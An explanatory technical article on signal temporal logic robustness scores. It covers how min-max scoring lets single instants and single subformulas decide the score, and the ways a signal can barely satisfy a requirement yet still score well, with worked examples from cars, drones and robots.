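# How min-max robustness scores in signal temporal logic mask parts of a signal and reward barely satisfying behavior

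## What does an STL robustness score measure?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time, such as the speed of a car during a test drive or the distance between a robot and the nearest wall. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004. Engineers use it to test, monitor and control cyber-physical systems, in which software acts on physical machinery. Given an STL requirement and a recording of a system's behavior, a program can check whether the recording satisfies the requirement. It can also compute a robustness score, a real number that is positive for satisfaction and negative for violation, and further from zero when the margin is larger. The score has several definitions. The standard one, which *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes as the most common in testing and monitoring,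 combines measurements using only minima, maxima and changes of sign.

### The language

A signal is one or more quantities recorded over time. Simulators usually output it as samples at separate instants, and software fills in the values between them. For example, *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) holds each sampled value constant until the next one arrives.

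A predicate is an inequality on the signal at one instant, such as speed ≤ 100. Its margin is the signed distance from the threshold. At 88 km/h the margin of speed ≤ 100 is 12, and at 105 km/h it is −5. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) calculates margins this way, as threshold minus value for an upper limit and value minus threshold for a lower one. In general, a predicate has the form f(x) ≥ 0, where f may combine several signals, and the margin is the value of f.

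Formulas are built from predicates using "not", "and", "or" and operators that apply over a window of time. The window is written in square brackets and measured from the current time.

- **Not:** not (brake > 0). The driver is off the brake.
- **And:** speed ≤ 100 and engine speed ≤ 4,500. Both limits hold now.
- **Or:** speed ≤ 30 or gap ≥ 10. The car is slow, or it has at least ten meters free ahead.
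- **Always (G):** G[0,20](speed ≤ 120). The speed stays at or below 120 for the next 20 seconds.
- **Eventually (F):** F[0,60](distance to charger ≤ 1). At some instant in the next minute the robot is within a meter of its charger.
- **Until (U):** (distance to person ≤ 2) U[0,30] (person's distance to exit ≤ 1). The robot stays close to the person until the person reaches the exit, which must happen within 30 seconds.

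Operators can be nested. A common pattern is the timed response, "always, if y > 0, then eventually x > 0 within a certain window". "If p then q" is shorthand for "not p, or q", so the pattern needs no new operator.

### From a verdict to a number

A yes-or-no answer discards information that matters for physical systems, where sensors are noisy and models are approximate. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate this with two oscillating signals and the requirement that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy the requirement, but one barely does, and adding a little bounded noise to that signal makes it violate the requirement.

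Their remedy was a score for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL whose basic statements refer to sets of values. A basic statement scores the distance from the current value to the edge of its set, positive inside and negative outside. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the idea for STL, with the value of f in place of the distance. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the score of formula φ at time t, the rules are:

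- a predicate f(x) ≥ 0 scores its margin, f(x(t));
- "not φ" scores −ρ(φ, t);
- "φ and ψ" scores the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t), and "φ or ψ" the larger;
- G[a,b] φ scores the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b;
- F[a,b] φ scores the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same instants;
- φ U[a,b] ψ takes each t′ in the window, finds the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the lowest score of φ from t up to t′, and keeps the largest result.

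Authors differ on small points, such as whether φ must still hold at the instant when ψ takes over. *ScanSTL* (Alcan, 2026) requires this, but Deshmukh and colleagues do not.

The minima and maxima follow from ordinary logic. If true is +1 and false is −1, then "and" is a minimum, "or" is a maximum, and "not" is a change of sign. "Always" is an "and" over instants, and "eventually" is an "or" over instants. Donzé and Maler first write the yes-or-no verdict in this form, then get the score by leaving out only the step that rounds each margin to +1 or −1.

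A made-up drive with five samples illustrates the rules. The first requirement is that the car always stays at or below 100 km/h, and the second is that it eventually slows to 70 km/h or less. Both time windows run from second 0 to second 4.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 82 | 91 | 97 | 84 | 66 | |
| Margin of speed ≤ 100 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 16 | 34 | always: minimum = 3 |
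| Margin of speed ≤ 70 | −12 | −21 | −27 | −14 | 4 | eventually: maximum = 4 |

The drive satisfies both requirements. Joining them with "and" gives min(3, 4) = 3, and joining them with "or" gives max(3, 4) = 4. The negation of the first, "at some instant the car exceeds 100", scores −3. For "speed ≤ 100 until speed ≤ 70", the end point must be second 4, because speed ≤ 70 has a negative margin at every other instant. The score is 3, the smaller of the margin of speed ≤ 70 at second 4, which is 4, and the lowest margin of speed ≤ 100 up to then, which is 3. Each of these scores is an entry in the table, with the sign flipped for the negation, and the instant it comes from is the formula's critical time.

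### What the number guarantees

A positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. A score of zero can mean either. For example, the predicates speed ≤ 100 and speed < 100 have the same margin, which is zero at exactly 100 km/h, but only the first predicate holds at that speed. Fainekos and Pappas therefore leave a score of zero undecided, while Deshmukh and colleagues count it as satisfaction.

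If the score is r, its magnitude guarantees that the verdict stays the same under any disturbance that moves every margin, at every instant, by less than |r|. Donzé and Maler state this as a theorem, adapting an earlier result of Fainekos and Pappas, who picture it as a tube around the signal. Any other signal that stays inside the tube gets the same verdict.

The minimum of several numbers changes by no more than the largest change in any of them, and the same is true of the maximum. Flipping the sign of a number doesn't affect the size of its change. A disturbance that shifts every margin by less than |r| therefore shifts the score of the whole formula by less than |r|, so the score can't cross zero. In the table, the "always" formula stays satisfied under any disturbance below 3 km/h, whatever its direction at each sample, because the peak of 97 stays under 100.

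A disturbance larger than the score may violate the requirement, but it doesn't have to. Fainekos and Pappas take a signal that rests at 0 and require that, at every moment, it lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the ranges run from −2 to 2, so the signal can tolerate any disturbance smaller than 2. But the score is only 1, because the signal is 1 away from the nearest edge of each range taken separately. They prove that this gap cannot arise for a satisfied formula that uses only "and" and "always" (with any "not" applied directly to predicates). The score never overstates the true tolerance, but it may understate it when the formula includes "or" or "eventually".

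The guarantee is also expressed in the units of the margins. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, prove that if each predicate's margin changes by at most a constant times the change in the signal, the score changes by at most a constant times the largest change in the signal, and that this overall constant depends on the predicates. An engineer could write speed ≤ 100 as 2 × (100 − speed) ≥ 0. The formula would be true on exactly the same drives, and the "always" score in the table would rise from 3 to 6, but the tolerable disturbance would still be 3 km/h. In a formula about both speed and engine speed, a score of 3 covers disturbances of less than 3 km/h in speed and less than 3 revolutions per minute in engine speed, if the predicates use those units.

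A theorem in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (2026) characterizes the same score using individual conditions of the form "this predicate holds at this instant". For δ of zero or more, the score is at least δ exactly when some set of these conditions suffices to make the whole formula true and every condition in the set holds with a margin of at least δ. For the "always" formula above, the set must include all five samples, and the smallest margin among them is 3. For "eventually", the last sample alone suffices.

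On either reading, a robustness score is a worst-case guarantee. It is also easy to mistake for a grade of quality, especially given how the literature describes it. In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) write that a higher score shows stronger satisfaction and infer that maximizing it is desirable, though they also fault the standard score for reflecting only the most satisfying or most violating part and propose averages instead. A second drive, with speeds of 97, 97, 97, 97 and 66, gets the same 3 and the same 4 as the drive in the table, even though the car now spends four of the five samples just under the limit. The equal scores are correct as statements about tolerable disturbances, since both drives fail at the same size of disturbance. Reading the scores as grades would require an argument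 that the two drives are equally good, which the definition does not provide.

A naive reading of the guarantee overlooks two kinds of disturbance, one of which is delay. Suppose the car held 82 km/h for one extra second at the start, so that everything in the table happened one second later. Its speed at second 4 would then be 84 km/h, the lowest speed in the window would be 82 km/h, and the "eventually" score would drop from 4 to −12. This is consistent with the theorem, because the delay changes the margin at second 4 from 4 to −14, a shift of 18, which is far more than the score of 4 covers. Donzé and Maler recognized this limitation and defined a separate score for shifts in time.

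Das and colleagues distinguish robustness from what they call resilience, the largest disturbance that the system producing the signal can undergo from a given starting state and still meet its requirement. A robustness score of 3 km/h refers to changes in the recorded speed. The headwind or slope needed to change the speed by that much depends on the car's dynamics, which the score does not take into account.

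### Two ways of using the score

Falsification is the search for an input that makes a system violate its requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the usual formulation, which is to minimize the score of the system's output signal over all permitted starting states and input signals. Any input that produces a negative score is a counterexample. The paper's running example is a simulated car with an automatic transmission and the requirement G[0,20](speed ≤ 120). An input consists of seven throttle positions and three brake values spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle at the first three control points, with none afterwards, brings the car to about 119.6 within the 20-second window and scores +0.42. Full throttle throughout brings it to about 120.2 and scores −0.21, a counterexample. A pass/fail verdict would record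 the first attempt only as a pass, while the score also shows how close it came to a violation. This information is valuable because each attempt requires a simulation, and blind attempts can fail for a long time. In the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools, uniform random sampling found no violation of this requirement in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

In controller optimization, an engineer uses a model of the system to search for control inputs, such as steering or heating commands, that make the resulting signal's score as high as possible. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) distinguish this from problems where the optimizer minimizes something else, such as energy or travel time, and only requires a score of at least zero. Maximizing the score is particularly useful when no behavior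 can satisfy the requirement in full, because the optimizer then returns the one with the smallest violation. When many behaviors satisfy the requirement, the score also determines which one the system carries out.

Either version can be used in model predictive control (MPC), which plans over a time horizon, applies the first step of the plan, and then plans again. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) translates STL formulas into mixed-integer constraints, which are linear inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers, and tests them on simplified models of a small power grid and a building's heating and ventilation. Tumova and colleagues show how such an encoding handles "eventually" by giving the solver one on-off variable for each instant and requiring it to switch on at least one. The score then can't exceed the margin at each instant whose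 variable is on.

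## How does a single instant come to decide the score?

In the five-sample drive, every score was one of the margins in the table, apart from a change of sign. The same holds for every STL formula over a sampled signal, because the minimum or maximum of several numbers is always one of those numbers. An average, by contrast, can be a new number, as when 2 and 4 average to 3.

*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) represents a formula as a finite graph. The predicates' margins at each instant enter at the bottom, each node above them takes a minimum or a maximum, and the score comes out at the top. Each node outputs one of the numbers it receives, so the score must be one of the numbers that entered at the bottom. This still holds when the formula contains negation. Negating a minimum gives the maximum of the negated numbers, as in −min(3, 4) = max(−3, −4) = −3, so an engineer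 can move every "not" down through the formula until it applies directly to predicates and only reverses the signs of their margins.

An example from Deshmukh and colleagues shows how little of a long signal affects the score. Suppose a robot must eventually pick up a parcel and, at that instant or later, reach the door, with no time limit. Let pᵢ be the margin for picking up the parcel at sample i and qⱼ the margin for reaching the door at sample j. The score is the largest value of min(pᵢ, qⱼ) over all pairs in which j is no earlier than i. A signal of 1,000 samples has 500,500 such pairs, and the score is the smaller margin of the best pair. A monitor can update the score sample by sample while storing only the highest p so far and the score of the best pair so far, because nothing else about the past can affect later scores.

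### Tracing the score back to its source

The critical time is the instant at which a predicate's margin equals the score, up to sign, and that predicate is the critical predicate. With finitely many samples, both must exist. In continuous time they may not, because a signal that jumps can approach its lowest value without ever reaching it. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)*, state that both exist for the systems they study, which are deterministic and can't switch modes infinitely often in a finite time.

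Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give a recursive procedure for finding the critical time. It starts with the whole formula at time 0 and works inward. At each step there is a current formula and a current time t:

1. If the formula is a predicate, stop. The critical time is t, and this is the critical predicate.
2. For "not φ", continue with φ at the same t. The score changes sign, but the critical time stays the same.
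3. For "φ and ψ", continue with whichever of the two has the lower score at t. For "φ or ψ", continue with the higher.
4. For G[a,b] φ, find the instant from t + a to t + b at which φ has its lowest score, and continue with φ at that instant. For F[a,b] φ, do the same with the highest score.
5. For φ U[a,b] ψ, first find the end point that gives "until" its score. Then find the instant from t up to that end point at which φ has its lowest score. Compare this lowest score with the score of ψ at the end point, and continue with the lower of the two.

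The "until" rule is the least obvious. In the drive from the previous section, "speed ≤ 100 until speed ≤ 70" scored 3, which was the margin of speed ≤ 100 at second 2. The critical time is therefore second 2 and the critical predicate is speed ≤ 100, even though the car completes the requirement two seconds later.

For more than a decade, testing software has been able to report which instant and which predicate decide the score. Yang (2013), in *Dynamic Programming algorithm for Computing Temporal Logic Robustness*, describes a program that returns them as the "most related iteration" and "most related predicate". In Yang's example, a room's temperature climbs steadily from 0 to 2 over two time units. One sensor beeps above 4 and another above 3, and the requirement is that at least one of them beeps. Neither does, and the score is −1 because the temperature peaks 1 below the second sensor's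 threshold. The critical predicate is therefore the second sensor's, and the critical time is 2, when the room is warmest. Raising the first sensor's threshold from 4 to 400 would change none of these results.

When several instants tie, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues take the earliest, and when the two sides of an "and" tie, they take the first. Yang's program also shows only one of the tied answers. Showing only one can mislead someone who reads it as a complete diagnosis.

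Damera and colleagues describe a robot arm that must stay out of a zone until it picks up a part, and they sketch its movement with nine samples. The arm is 0.25 outside the zone in the first three, 0.02 inside it in the next three, and 0.04 outside it in the last three. Suppose the pick must happen during the last three samples, when the predicate for the pick has a margin of 0.8. Every possible pick time then gives the same score, −0.02, because the arm has already been in the zone. The procedure breaks ties by choosing the earliest instant, so it returns sample 4. But moving the arm out of the zone at sample 4 alone would not change the score, because the arm is just as far inside it at samples 5 and 6.

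### In a nested formula, the inner instant counts

Rule 4 requires the procedure to continue after it finds the best or worst instant for an outer operator, because stopping there gives the wrong answer whenever another temporal operator is nested inside. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show this with G[0,10] F[1,3](x ≥ 0), which requires x to reach at least 0 between one and three seconds after every instant in the first ten seconds. In their plot, the outer operator has its worst instant at time 2, but the score depends on the value at time 3, the highest point in the window that the inner operator examines from time 2. Lowering the signal slightly at time 3 cuts the score from 0.6 to 0.54.

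As a smaller example, let x be a drone's height in meters above a minimum altitude, sampled once a second. The requirement F[0,2] G[0,2](x ≥ 0) means that at some instant in the next two seconds, the drone must begin a two-second stretch at or above the minimum. The samples at times 0 to 4 are 3, 1, 4, 2 and 3.

| Start of the stretch | Samples in it | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 2 | 1 |
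| 2 | 4, 2, 3 | 2 |

"Eventually" takes the largest of the three minima, so the score is 2. The outer operator selects the stretch that starts at time 2, and the inner operator selects the lowest sample in that stretch, x(3) = 2. The critical time is therefore 3, and the critical sample is x(3). At time 2 the drone is 4 meters above the minimum, its highest point in the flight, but being even higher at that time would not raise the score.

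Changing one sample at a time shows what each of them can do:

| Sample | Value | Score stays at 2 while the sample is | Outside that range, the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(0) | 3 | anything | |
| x(1) | 1 | at most 2 | rises with x(1), but only to 3 |
| x(2) | 4 | at least 2 | falls with x(2), without limit |
| x(3) | 2 | exactly 2 | rises with x(3) to 3, or falls with it to 1 |
| x(4) | 3 | at least 2 | falls with x(4), but only to 1 |

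The differences depend on which stretches each sample belongs to. x(0) belongs only to the first, where x(1) already limits the minimum to 1. x(2) belongs to all three, so if the drone drops far enough at that instant, the minimum of every stretch falls, and so does the score. Even the critical sample has limited influence. If x(3) rises above 3, x(4) becomes the lowest sample of the last stretch, and if x(3) falls below 1, the first stretch becomes the best one.

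The samples can also vary together within the ranges in the third column. If x(3) stays at 2, x(0) can take any value, x(1) any value up to 2, and x(2) and x(4) any value from 2 upward. So the flights −50, −50, 2, 2, 2 and 1000, 2, 1000, 2, 1000 both have the same score as the original, although the drone is 50 meters too low at two of the five samples in the first flight and stays at least 2 meters above the minimum throughout the second.

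This family leaves out some signals that score 2. x(1) can exceed 2 as long as x(0) is at most 2, as in 0, 1000, 4, 2, 3. Other signals get the same score from a different critical sample, such as 2, 5, 5, 0, 0, where the first stretch is the best and the critical time is 0. The set is easier to describe for a plain "always" requirement on x ≥ 0, where a signal scores r if its lowest sample is r, however high the others are. For a plain "eventually" requirement, a signal scores r if its highest sample is r, however low the others are.

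### Locality and masking

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) names two consequences of using minima and maxima: locality, where the signal's value at a single time point determines the score, and masking, where the satisfaction of the other parts of the formula contributes nothing to the score.

Locality, where one instant decides the score, can occur without masking, where one part of the formula hides another. The requirement that a car always stays at or below 100 km/h has only one predicate, so nothing can be masked, but one instant still decides its score. The requirement "speed ≤ 100 and engine speed ≤ 4,500", applied only to the present moment, involves a single instant, but masking still occurs. If the speed margin is 3 and the engine margin is 40, the score is 3, and it would also be 3 if the engine margin were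 4 or 4,000. Adding "always" in front of this requirement produces both effects. If a different score averaged over time but kept the minimum for "and", every instant would count, but the engine's margin could still have no effect on the result.

The distinction disappears in the graph, because a minimum from "and" works exactly like a minimum from "always". Damera and colleagues therefore treat the two as one effect, in which the score depends on one operand at one time. The distinction still matters to the person reading the score, partly because margins of one predicate at different instants share a unit, while margins of different predicates may not. Papers also use the terms inconsistently. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) defines them the same way in its introduction but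 swaps them in a later passage. In *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), the "masking approach" is an unrelated technique that uses arrays of zeros and ones to pick out the samples in each time window, so that software can evaluate all the windows at once.

One value determines the score, but finding that value requires all the others. We can tell that 97 km/h was the car's highest speed only by looking at the rest of the drive. A masked part of a formula also starts to affect the score if its own margin crosses the critical margin. If the engine's margin drops from 40 to −5, the score becomes −5 and the engine masks the speed. Locality and masking therefore apply only while parts of the signal stay within certain limits, though those limits can be very wide, as with the drone.

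Mehdipour and colleagues argue that masking deprives optimizers of information about how to improve a solution, and that locality leads to solutions that are brittle to noise. The claim about noise seems too strong, because disturbances smaller than the score can't change the verdict. It makes more sense for noise that is usually small and occasionally large.

Suppose one robot comes within range of its charger at a single sample and another does so at ten samples, each time with a margin of 0.5 meters. Both score 0.5 on "eventually reach the charger". A 2-meter error in one reading can change the first robot's result from pass to fail, while the second robot would still have nine good samples.

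### What happens to the derivatives

Many optimization methods rely on derivatives, which measure how fast the score changes when a sample changes slightly. In the drone example, the derivative is 1 for x(3) and 0 for the other four samples. For any formula, if no other margin ties with the critical one, all sufficiently similar signals have the same critical time and critical predicate. The score then changes exactly as that margin does, and small changes at other instants have no effect.

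*Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), which covers computing such derivatives in software, warns that nested minima and maxima can make many of them zero and concentrate the whole gradient (the list of all the derivatives) at a single point. The paper adds that the score can be highly sensitive to one point of the signal. "Sensitive" here means that the score depends entirely on that point. The score doesn't exaggerate what happens there, since it never changes by more than the margins do.

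The score's derivative can be zero for a sample but nonzero for the control input at the same instant. The drone's height at time 3 depends on its starting state and everything its motors did before then, so changing the thrust at time 0 may well change the score. Damera and colleagues write the gradient with respect to the controls as a weighted sum, with one term for each margin. With exact minima and maxima and no ties, the critical margin gets all the weight. If that margin depends only on the system's state at the critical time, later control inputs have a derivative of zero, even if they change the rest of the flight. The critical predicate may also combine several signals. For example, if it limits the distance between two drones, the positions of both at the critical time affect the score.

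For a plain safety requirement, which is to always avoid some unsafe set of states, the critical time is useful even for larger changes. Yaghoubi and Fainekos prove that a new trajectory scores lower than the old one if, at the old critical time, it is closer to the unsafe point that was nearest before. The new score is the minimum over all instants, so it can't exceed the new distance at the old critical time, which is already smaller than the old score. This holds regardless of the rest of the trajectory, and some methods of searching for failures use it. However, moving away from the unsafe set at the old critical time doesn't raise the score if the trajectory comes equally close at another instant.

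The critical sample can also jump when the signal changes only slightly. Suppose the speed in a drive peaks at 97.0 km/h at second 2 and at 96.9 at second 18. For the requirement that speed always stays at or below 100, the score is 3.0 and the critical time is second 2. If the second peak rises by 0.2, the critical time moves to second 18 and the score falls by only 0.1, to 2.9, in line with the bound of Das and colleagues. But the derivative at second 2 drops to zero, while the one at second 18 jumps from zero to full size, so an optimizer that was working on the first peak now gets information only about the second.

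At the changeover, the two margins tie and the score usually has no derivative. A signal chosen at random would almost never have such a tie, but optimization produces them systematically, because raising the lowest of several margins eventually brings it level with the next lowest.

Uzun and colleagues observed the effect when they maximized a smooth approximation of the minimum of five values. In each round only the lowest value rose noticeably, until eventually a different value became the lowest. It took many rounds for all five to become positive. When they used the maximum instead of the minimum, the value that started highest kept rising and stayed the highest. A method that follows the derivative therefore improves the parts of an "and" in turn, but for an "or" it tends to keep improving whichever alternative started highest.

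*Control Using the Smooth Robustness of Temporal Logic* (Pant, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) gives an example in which an optimizer gets stuck at a point where the score has no derivative. A point in the plane must stay out of a square centered at the origin with corners at (±1, ±1), and the score is the point's signed distance from the edge of the square. The search area extends to 2.5 in each direction, so the best positions are its corners, such as (2.5, 2.5). A standard gradient-based optimizer started at the center of the square and stopped at (1, 1), a corner of the square, where two sides are equally close and the score is 0. Numerical estimation of the gradient failed there, and the optimizer took smaller and smaller steps without ever getting clear of the square.

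## In which senses can a signal barely satisfy a requirement and still score well?

When Fainekos and Pappas described a signal that "barely" satisfies its requirement, they meant that a little bounded noise would make it fail. A signal can also barely satisfy a requirement by meeting it only for a moment, by meeting it just before a deadline, by meeting only one of several permitted alternatives, or by keeping a quantity close to its limit when the choice of units hides how close it is. A signal that barely satisfies a requirement in Fainekos and Pappas's sense always gets a low min-max score, but in the other cases it can score as high as a signal that satisfies the requirement comfortably.

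### A thin margin in value

A thin margin does give a plain "always" requirement a low score. As with the two five-sample drives that both scored 3, what the score leaves out is whether the signal came that close once or throughout:

| Instant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | "Always" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins of a signal with one dip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Margins of a flat signal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

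Mehdipour and colleagues use a pair like this to argue for their average-based score. When a signal satisfies an "always" requirement, they add 1 to each margin, take the geometric mean and subtract 1. This gives 0.41 for the signal with one dip and 0.1 for the flat one.

Whether the difference matters depends on the disturbance. If every margin falls by 0.2, both signals violate the requirement. If only one margin falls by 0.2, at a random instant, the flat signal always fails and the dipping signal fails one time in five. Noise might instead affect each sample independently, with a 5% chance of lowering its margin by more than 0.1 and no chance of lowering it by 0.5 or more. The dipping signal would then fail 5% of the time and the flat signal 23%.

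For "eventually", a thin margin in value also gives a low score. A low "eventually" score means that the margin was low at every instant in the window, whereas a low "always" score means only that it was low at the worst instant. The reverse is true of high scores, since an "always" score of 0.5 means that every margin was at least 0.5, while an "eventually" score of 0.5 requires only one margin that large.

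### A short duration

A signal can score well on "eventually" by satisfying the predicate very briefly. Mehdipour and colleagues compare three signals on the requirement F[1,4](S > 0.5), with four samples in the window. All three peak at 1, so each has a min-max score of 0.5.

Their average-based score separates the signals. For a satisfied "eventually", it adds up the positive margins and divides by the number of samples, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The sums over the four samples are therefore 2, 1 and 0.5. Since no margin exceeds 0.5, the signal with a sum of 2 must be at its peak in all four samples. The signal with a sum of 0.5 reaches its peak once, so it can be above the threshold only in that sample.

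Mehdipour and colleagues also give a continuous-time example using step responses. A step response is a system's output after its input jumps from one constant value to another, and it often overshoots before it settles. They plot the first second of two step responses and ask whether the output ever exceeds 1.2. Both outputs peak 0.3 above that threshold, so both score 0.3, even though one exceeds it only in a brief spike and the other stays above it much longer. They add that sampling at less than 15 Hz would miss the spike and produce a score of zero or less.

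Engineers usually want to limit overshoot. The requirement that the output always stay at or below 1.2 is the negation of this example's formula, and both systems score −0.3 on that requirement. So the score also doesn't distinguish a momentary violation of "always" from a sustained one.

The "eventually" score is correct here, because the formula requires the condition to hold at only one instant. An engineer who needs a longer stay can use F[0,60] G[0,5](distance to charger ≤ 1), which requires the robot to stay within a meter of its charger for five seconds, starting at some point in the first minute. A robot that only passes by the charger would get a negative score. But the engineer has to choose the duration in advance, and the score doesn't reward a robot for staying ten seconds instead of five.

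### Satisfaction just before a deadline

Donzé and Maler illustrate the problem with deadlines by sketching several signals for the requirement that x be positive at some instant in a window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a short positive spike, and one becomes positive only just before the window closes. All three reach the same maximum, so they have the same score. Donzé and Maler then delay the third signal slightly, and it violates the requirement.

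Time robustness, a separate score for shifts in time, measures margins in units of time. It has one version for delays and one for events that happen too early. In the version for delays, a predicate that holds at a given instant scores the length of time it has already held, and one that fails scores minus the length of time it has already failed. The usual minima and maxima then combine these numbers.

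For example, three robots could each satisfy the requirement F[0,60](distance to charger ≤ 1) by coming within half a meter of the charger in the first 60 seconds.

| Time spent within a meter of the charger | Min-max score | Time robustness for delays | Longest delay of the whole signal that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 10 to second 50 | 0.5 | 40 s | 50 s |
| Second 20 to second 21 | 0.5 | 1 s | 40 s |
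| Second 59 to second 75 | 0.5 | 1 s | 1 s |

Time robustness distinguishes the long visit from the other two, but it gives the brief visit and the late one the same value because Donzé and Maler's guarantee allows the arrival and departure to shift by different amounts. If the robot with the one-second visit arrived a second later but left at the same time, there would be no visit, even though the deadline was still 39 seconds away.

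The last column gives the tolerance when everything shifts together. Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, call this synchronous temporal robustness and compare it with an asynchronous version, similar to Donzé and Maler's, that lets different predicates shift by different amounts. They prove that the synchronous value is never smaller in magnitude than the asynchronous one, as the table illustrates. The synchronous value identifies the late arrival, but it makes the one-second visit look almost as safe as the 40-second one. An engineer who cares about both lateness and brevity therefore needs both values.

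Time robustness also masks parts of a signal, because it uses the same minima and maxima. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) gives an example in which a signal completes one of two subtasks, but the violation of the other determines the time robustness of the whole formula.

Many motion planners optimize only the min-max score on signal values. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) find only a few that optimize time robustness and none that optimizes Donzé and Maler's combination of the two scores.

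A positive min-max score guarantees some tolerance to delay if the signal changes slowly. If no margin can change by more than L per second, a delay of d seconds changes each margin by at most L × d. The delayed signal therefore still satisfies the requirement if L × d is less than the original score.

In the five-sample drive, the requirement to slow to 70 km/h by second 4 scored 4, and the car lost 18 km/h in the last second, its fastest change of speed. If the speed changes evenly between samples, the drive can tolerate any delay below 4/18 of a second, or about 0.22 seconds. With a longer delay, the car would still be going faster than 70 km/h at the deadline. The score of 4 does not measure this tolerance, which also depends on how fast the car brakes. A car with the same score that lost at most 2 km/h per second could be almost two seconds late and still meet the requirement.

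### One alternative out of several

An "or" takes the score of its best alternative, so the score is low if that alternative holds by only a small margin. But the score doesn't show whether the other alternatives also hold, only that none scores higher.

Suppose a car must satisfy "speed ≤ 30 or gap ≥ 10", with speed in km/h and the gap to the car ahead in meters. A car traveling at 80 km/h with a gap of 12 meters has margins of −50 and 2, so it scores 2. A car traveling at 28 km/h with the same gap has margins of 2 and 2, so it also scores 2. If the gap sensor reads 3 meters too high, the real gap is 9 meters in both cases. The fast car then violates the requirement, while the slow car still satisfies it because of its speed. But if both margins are 3 too high, both cars fail.

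Mehdipour and colleagues give a milder example, in which the other alternative holds only weakly. An "or" whose two alternatives both score 1 gets a score of 1, and so does an "or" whose alternatives score 1 and 0.2. The average-based score that Mehdipour and colleagues use is 1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second. Whether the second pair deserves a lower score depends on why the requirement contains an "or". If the alternatives are backups for each other, having both is safer. If they are different ways to do the same job, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, a robot can't do both at once, and a lower score would penalize it for choosing one.

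The same applies to "if p then q", which means "not p, or q". Suppose a robot must always obey the rule that if a person is within 2 meters, its speed is at most 1 meter per second. A robot that moves at 3 meters per second but stays at least 10 meters from everyone scores at least 8, even though the speed condition fails the whole time with a margin of −2. The high score reflects only the robot's distance from people, so it is no evidence that the robot would slow down if someone approached.

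### A thin margin hidden by another signal's units

A minimum compares margins without regard to their units. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, a robot's position must exceed 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and its battery level must exceed 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. At position 6, the position margin is 1. The battery margin is 1 at level 31 and 70 at level 100. The score is the smaller of the two margins, so it is 1 whether the battery is barely above its limit or full.

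Changing the units changes the result, although the robot and the requirement stay the same:

| How the engineer writes the margins at position 6 | Score with battery at 31 | Score with battery at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Position from 0 to 10, battery from 0 to 100 | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(1, 70) = 1 |
| Position from 0 to 10, battery from 0 to 1 | min(1, 0.01) = 0.01 | min(1, 0.7) = 0.7 |
| Each margin divided by the length of its scale | min(0.1, 0.01) = 0.01 | min(0.1, 0.7) = 0.1 |

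With the battery on a scale from 0 to 1, the low battery affects the score, but the battery now masks the position. Even a full battery has a margin of only 0.7, so moving the robot from position 6 to position 10 would not change the score.

Mehdipour and colleagues consider normalization essential in practice. With it, the low battery now reduces the score from 0.1 to 0.01 (last row). But masking remains, because any battery level from 40 to 100 gives the same score of 0.1.

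Dividing by the length of the scale also implies that an error of 1 in position is as serious as an error of 10 in battery level, which may not be true. If the position sensor is typically accurate to 0.01 and the battery gauge to 5, a position margin of 1 is a hundred times the sensor's typical error, while a battery margin of 1 is a fifth of the gauge's. An engineer who wants the score to indicate the risk from measurement error would do better to divide each margin by its sensor's typical error. The same mismatch of units causes the scale problem when a program searches for failures.

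The worst-case guarantee holds in every row of the table, but in the first row it covers only battery errors smaller than 1. If the gauge shows 31 but reads 2 too high, the battery is actually at 29, which violates the requirement.

### Is satisfaction at a single instant fragile?

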